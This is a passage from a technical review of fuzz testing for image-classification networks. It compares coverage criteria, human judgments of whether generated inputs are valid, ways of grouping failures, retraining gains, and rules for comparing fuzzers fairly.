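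### When coverage costs more than small steps

The choice of coverage criterion had little effect on the retraining results but a large effect on the running time, which ranged from about 128 minutes for latent space class dispersion to more than two days for *k*-multisection coverage. Neuron coverage took about 18.6 hours on average.

Latent space class dispersion needs only the outputs of the network's last layer, 100 numbers per image on CIFAR-100. The fuzzer compares these outputs with the average for the seed's class and keeps a mutant if its outputs are further from that average than its parent's. Moving away from the class may also be a better sign that a failure is near than activating a new neuron. Two other criteria that use the last layer's outputs were nearly as fast, at 148 and 152 minutes.

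The CIFAR-100 times show how much this matters. Suppose that each step towards a failure takes one iteration, and that the search needs 7 large steps or 70 small ones:

| Criterion | Time for 15,000 iterations | Time per iteration | 7 large steps | 70 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 126 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Neuron coverage | 2,406 minutes | 9.6 seconds | 67 seconds | 11 minutes |
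| *k*-multisection coverage | 9,354 minutes | 37.4 seconds | 4.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

Small steps with the fastest criterion are more than seven times as fast as large steps with *k*-multisection coverage. In this case, switching from the slow criterion to the fastest one saves more time than making the steps ten times larger.

The slow criterion didn't even produce the highest *k*-multisection coverage. On CIFAR-100, the failures from the run it guided covered 75.83 per cent of the sections, while those from the run guided by latent space class dispersion covered 79.83 per cent.

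Much of the running time probably comes from how the program is written rather than from the coverage criterion. Vekariya and colleagues divide each neuron's range into 1,500 sections and attribute the running time to checking every section. But a program can calculate the section number directly. If a neuron's range runs from 0 to 10 and its output is 3.201, then 1,500 × 3.201/10 = 480.15, so the output is in section 481. This one calculation replaces 1,500 checks, and a graphics card can do it for every neuron at once.

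The 2026 batch fuzzer handles plain neuron coverage in this way and tested 524 CIFAR-100 mutants per second. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network and a much older graphics card, neuron coverage took 9.6 seconds per iteration. Better hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even allowing for several mutants in each iteration.

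## Judging whether the generated inputs are worth having

A fast fuzzer can report tens of thousands of failing inputs in a few minutes. Some will be unreadable, some will show the model giving a reasonable answer, and many may be near-copies of one another. A tester can sort them with four questions, in this order, so that no effort goes into images that have already failed an earlier one:

1. Would a person recognise the image as something the model is meant to classify?
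2. Is the model's answer wrong?
3. Does the failure differ from the ones the tester already has?
4. Does retraining on it improve the model's answers on images it has never seen?

### What people see in the images

Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella put the first two questions to 220 people in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They used five tools to collect images that had made a classifier give an unexpected label. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a trained image generator, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as a vector outline and moves its control points. For this study, DeepXplore searched for errors in one network instead of disagreements among several.

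Each tool supplied 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not generate photographs and so supplied none for ImageNet. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each assigned the image a class or answered that it showed none. The researchers discarded images if the two workers disagreed about whether they were valid.

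In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the seed's class.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81; 92 | 77; 79 | 90; 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100; 99 | 96; 50 | 100; 95 |
| Sinvad | 100; 58 | 90; 9 | 60; 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99; 54 | 81; 46 | 100; 100 |
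| DeepJanus | 100; 93 | 61; 9 | – |

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can give it any of the available labels, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 counts as valid, even though the model may be right to answer 6. Of the SVHN house-number images Sinvad generated, 90 per cent looked like digits, but only 9 per cent of those still looked like 5s, so roughly 8 in 100 reported failures were real errors. The same calculation for DeepXplore gives about 75 per cent on MNIST and 61 per cent on SVHN.

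Some of these figures are uncertain. On SVHN, the two workers agreed about validity for only 68 to 76 per cent of each tool's images, and dropping the rest removes the hardest cases to judge. On ImageNet, one image changes a figure by 5 percentage points, and the Sinvad figure is based on only ten images. The study also used only one class per dataset, and a digit 5 may be easier or harder to make invalid than a 1.

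DeepXplore's lighting operator turned some seeds almost completely white or black. DLFuzz's much smaller changes left nearly every image readable. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed.

### Why an automatic check isn't enough

The same study compared people's judgments with those of two automatic validators, the variational autoencoder that Dola and colleagues used and a similar tool called SelfOracle. Both reject images that they can't reconstruct well. On average, they agreed with people 78 per cent of the time.

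Both validators accepted all 25 of the MNIST and ImageNet images that people rejected, a serious weakness that the average does not show. On ImageNet, they accepted every image from every tool, so their 87 per cent agreement with people is only the share of images that people judged valid.

Dola and colleagues' validator did even worse on DeepXplore's digits, rejecting 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepting all 18 that they couldn't. The readable digits often had grey backgrounds, which MNIST's training images never have. The unreadable ones may have included nearly black images, which an autoencoder trained on black backgrounds would reconstruct easily. The 42 per cent rejection rate Dola and colleagues reported in 2021 therefore probably overstates how many images people would find unreadable.

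For now, a tester has to show people a random sample of the failures. These people should see neither the seed's label nor the model's answer, and should be able to reply "none of these". If 70 out of 100 sampled images turn out to be real errors, the share among all the failures is probably between 61 and 79 per cent.

### Grouping failures that share a cause

A raw count of failures can include the same fault many times, as Pei and colleagues warned, so grouping similar failures gives a better idea of how many faults there are. Riccio and Tonella describe a study in which Attaoui and colleagues clustered images by their features and asked people to work out what had gone wrong. People did no worse with five images from a cluster than with 10 to 15, so they don't have to look at every image in it.

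A simple way to form the groups is as follows:

1. Separate the failures by the seed's label and the model's wrong answer, so that 4s read as 9s form one set.
2. Extract each image's features with a separate network, as CAGFuzz does with VGG-19.
3. Take the images in random order. Compare each one with the first image of every existing group in its set, using cosine similarity.
4. Add the image to the most similar group if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, start a new group with it.

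Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the tester has five images of 4s that the model misclassified as 9s. The second and third images score 0.98 and 0.97 against the first, so they join its group. The fourth scores 0.71 against the first, so it starts a new group. The fifth scores 0.70 against the first and 0.96 against the fourth, so it joins the second group, and the tester counts two distinct failures instead of five.

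The threshold needs testing on the images being used. It should group copies of one failure that differ only by faint added noise, and separate failures that look unrelated to a person. VGG-19 features may separate photographs well but digits badly, which is also a concern for CAGFuzz's similarity check.

This method groups pictures that look alike, which isn't quite the same as grouping faults. If a hundred different photographs all fail when they are made 70 levels darker, it may report a hundred groups, although a single weakness in dim light could explain them all. Grouping the same failures by mutation operator would give one group. Both counts are worth reporting. A more direct test of whether groups share a fault is to retrain the model on one group, see whether the failures in the others disappear, and compare the result with a second model retrained on the same number of ordinary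 images.

### Coverage is a poor substitute for these checks

Coverage is much easier to measure than any of this. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether a set of images that activates more neurons is also more varied and exposes more faults.

They started with two standard gradient attacks and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding activity spread evenly across a layer's neurons. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using eight networks and many settings. They calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

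| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the model | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images were, by two automatic scores | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the model's answers were spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations in the first row came from the same network under the same attack. Even in that case, lowering the activation threshold from 0.2 to 0 changed the correlation from 0.76 to −0.67. Because the correlation can reverse when the tester changes one arbitrary setting, the measure can't reliably indicate how many faults a test set exposes.

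Harel-Canada and colleagues go further and argue that raising coverage makes a test set worse at finding faults. The evidence for this is weaker, because many of the 33 negative correlations are close to zero. The average success rate of the attacks did fall from 65 per cent without the coverage term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. But almost any competing goal would make the attacks less effective, as the coverage term did in DeepXplore's ablation.

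The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that higher coverage brings variety. In one MNIST experiment, the researchers began with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and changed them to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the images as 8s. Images of 8s tend to activate more neurons, so making all the images look more like 8s was an easy way to raise coverage.

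The search in this experiment tried to maximise coverage, while DeepHunter uses coverage only to decide which passing mutants to keep. Coverage could be a poor goal but still a tolerable filter, since keeping almost any passing mutants lets changes build up. The results are therefore stronger evidence against scoring a finished test set by its coverage than against using coverage inside the fuzzing loop.

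Other researchers had similar doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier tools probably owed their success to searching for adversarial images, not to the coverage they reached. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined 100 networks and found that those with high coverage weren't necessarily robust. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found more failures with gradient methods than with coverage-guided generation. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found the same.

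*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still treats neuron activity as a way to tell whether inputs have covered all the possible cases. In the 2026 experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, the choice of coverage criterion hardly affected the results of retraining, which gives little reason to prefer one criterion over another.

### NSGen's semantic guidance

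A fuzzer could look at what neurons respond to instead of just counting them. Huang, Sun and colleagues point out in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024) that several neurons often respond to the same thing, such as a bird's crest, so activating a second crest neuron raises coverage without testing anything new.

The tool NSGen first generates a short description of each neuron from the parts of images that activate it most strongly. For a seed and its mutant, it finds the neurons that contributed most to the model's answer and joins their descriptions into one text for each input. It then uses CLIP, a model that relates text to pictures, to measure how similar the two texts are. A low similarity suggests that the model reached its answer for the mutant in a different way, and NSGen uses this score to guide further mutation.

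The developers compared NSGen with 12 coverage criteria on three networks and four image sets, including ImageNet. They report that it triggered 21.4 to 61.2 per cent more faults than the best existing criterion. Most changes of criterion have produced smaller improvements. The descriptions could also help a tester understand why a group of images failed.

But a count of triggered faults is not enough to answer any of the four questions. The score is also risky because changing what the picture shows is one of the surest ways to make a model use different features. If blur removes the crest, beak and feathers, the descriptions will differ greatly, and the correct label may change too. People would need to label a sample of failures from both NSGen and its best rival to establish whether the 21.4 per cent is a gain in real errors.

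### Whether retraining helps on unseen images

Wang and colleagues took a different approach with RobOT. They judge a test image by how much it should help when the model retrains on it. Their measure, called first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the model's error could rise within the permitted distance of the seed. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x)=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-(x-x_0)\cdot g$$

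Here *x*₀ is the seed, *x* is the mutant, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and *g* is the gradient of the model's error at *x*. The first term is how much the error could increase if every pixel moved by ε in the most harmful direction. The second is the part of that increase that the mutation has already produced.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the limit is 10 levels and the gradient is (0.02, −0.01). The first term is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. For a mutant whose first pixel is 10 levels brighter, the second term is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so its FOL is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Also darkening the second pixel by 10 levels would raise the second term to 0.3 and bring FOL to 0, if the gradient stayed the same. A value near 0 therefore suggests that the mutant is about as damaging as any nearby image.

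When the limit is on straight-line distance instead, RobOT uses ε times the length of the gradient. A value near zero can be ambiguous, because the gradient is also close to zero when the model is correct and very confident. RobOT's fuzzer avoids this problem in its results by saving only images whose label has changed.

Wang and colleagues ran this fuzzer and ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, for the same length of time. They retrained each model on the images and measured its accuracy on adversarial examples. These are the results after 20 minutes:

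| Image set | Test images, RobOT | Test images, ADAPT | Robustness gain, RobOT | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.02% | 54.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.03% | 27.24% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 39.99% | 34.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.36% | 20.54% |

ADAPT produced more images than RobOT on all four sets, but RobOT's images improved the model more each time, so ranking the tools by image count would have put the less useful one first.

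It is less clear that FOL explains RobOT's better results. ADAPT was set to spend 10 seconds on each seed, or 20 on CIFAR-10. If it worked on one seed at a time, it used only about 120 seeds in 20 minutes, generating roughly 75 images from each on MNIST. Wang and colleagues note that ADAPT makes many images around one seed. RobOT may have done better partly because it used more seeds. The final test may also have favoured RobOT, because its adversarial examples came from attacks that search for inputs that increase the model's error, much as RobOT does.

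Robustness to one type of failure doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Wang and colleagues retrained models on images from standard attacks. The retrained models were about 19 to 26 percentage points less accurate on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT than on the attack images.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested coverage on a harder task: finding people in photographs of crowds with YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects. They used 10,000 images for training, another 5,000 for finding failures, and a further 4,370 for the final test. Keeping these sets separate avoids the overlap between seeds and test images that makes the retraining gains of CAGFuzz and of Vekariya and colleagues hard to interpret.

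A mutant counted as a failure if it cut the detector's score to 60 per cent or less of its value on the original image, or to 30 per cent in a stricter version. For some models, the mutant also needed higher coverage than the original. The table shows the average improvement in score after retraining, relative to the first detector.

| Final test images | Natural mutations, with → without coverage | Adversarial mutations, with → without coverage |
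|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.29% → 25.93% | 26.35% → 27.16% |
| Adversarial | 60.25% → 63.46% | 63.50% → 67.19% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise | 36.71% → 39.34% | 35.93% → 36.38% |

Leaving out the coverage rule gave the better result in five of the six comparisons. The gaps are small, and each "without" figure averages only two models, so this is evidence that the rule didn't help, but not that it did harm. The rule also compared each mutant only with its own original. A rule based on neurons that no earlier image had activated might have done better.

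The improvements from retraining need another control, because the failures came from photographs that the first detector had never trained on, and extra photographs of crowds would probably have helped even without mutation. To measure what fuzzing contributed, a tester should retrain one copy of the model on the failures, one on the unaltered seeds, and one on random mutants of the same seeds that the original model got right. The tester should then compare all three on ordinary images and on failures generated, preferably by more than one fuzzer, from seeds that none of the copies trained on.

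### From 10,000 executions to distinct failures

In this example with invented numbers, a tester gives two fuzzers the same seeds and 10,000 executions each. Fuzzer A puts no limit on total perturbation, and fuzzer B limits each mutant's distance from its seed. People then label every failing input.

| | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failing inputs reported | 1,000 | 400 |
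| Readable | 450 | 380 |
| Readable, and still the seed's class | 300 | 360 |
| Groups of similar failures | 30 | 90 |
| Yield (valid failing inputs per execution) | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Executions per distinct failure | 333 | 111 |

A leads on the raw count, 1,000 to 400, but falls behind once people remove the unreadable images and those that now show another class. B also finds three times as many distinct failures. A's images take more work to check, because people have to look at 1,000 of them to find 300 real errors.

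Labelling only a sample could leave the ranking in doubt. If people checked 100 failures from each fuzzer and found 30 real errors for A and 90 for B, A's yield would probably lie between 2.1 and 3.9 per cent and B's between 3.4 and 3.8 per cent, so the ranges would overlap. Labelling 400 from each would lower the top of A's range to about 3.4 per cent and give B's yield exactly, which is enough to separate them.

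Speed could reverse the order again. If A ran four times as many executions per hour as B and its yield stayed the same, it would find 1,200 valid failing inputs in the time B took to find 360. But A's 30 groups would have to triple to match B's 90, which is unlikely if A mostly keeps finding the same faults.

### Rules for a fair comparison

| Hold equal | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Seeds | The same images, all correctly classified at the start, with a record of how many each tool used |
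| Time | The same hardware, and a clock that includes training a generator and measuring coverage |
| Executions | A count of every run of the model, including runs that only measure coverage |
| Total perturbation | One limit, measured from the original seed |
| Baselines | Each rival's complete method, at settings that suit the model under test |

A test can't give tools both equal time and equal executions unless they run at the same speed. The simplest solution is to record the time and execution count whenever a tool finds a failure, then compare the tools at equal times and again at equal counts. A mixed limit, such as the 10,000 iterations or six hours in Huang and colleagues' example for NSGen, causes trouble because a slow criterion could run out of time while a fast one completes every iteration.

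A limit on total perturbation also has to suit both tools being compared. A tester comparing DeepHunter with a gradient method should either allow only pixel changes or measure the perturbation from a rotated reference image, as DeepHunter does. If neither is possible, human labels are a better common standard than any distance.

CAGFuzz's comparison uses only DeepHunter's transformations, so it can't show which fuzzer is better, because the parts left out can decide the result. The counts also depend on random choices. Running each tool at least five times, with a new random seed each time, would show how much they vary by chance.

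### What carries over to large models

These experiments used networks such as LeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and YOLOv3, which are far smaller than current general-purpose models. Even the 2026 comparison by Vekariya and colleagues used digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-100. None of this work measures yield on a large model that accepts both images and text.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because Sinvad's validity figures differ even between two image sets, MNIST and ImageNet.

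The doubts about coverage extend beyond small classifiers to the person detector that Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied. That is some reason to expect them to apply to larger networks too, but it is only one study of one detector. Many commercial models also run only as web services that don't reveal neuron outputs, so an outside tester couldn't measure their coverage.

The oracle changes most when the model answers in sentences instead of picking a label from a list. Such a model may describe a seed as "a red car" and its mutant as "a parked vehicle", and both can be right. A fuzzer that reported every change of wording would produce many false failures. The tester would have to either ask questions with a short list of allowed answers, or have people or another model judge whether two answers conflict.

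Each execution also takes much more computation, or money if a service charges per query, so a low yield is more wasteful. Before a long campaign on such a model, a tester could estimate the yield by running a few hundred executions and having people label every reported failure.
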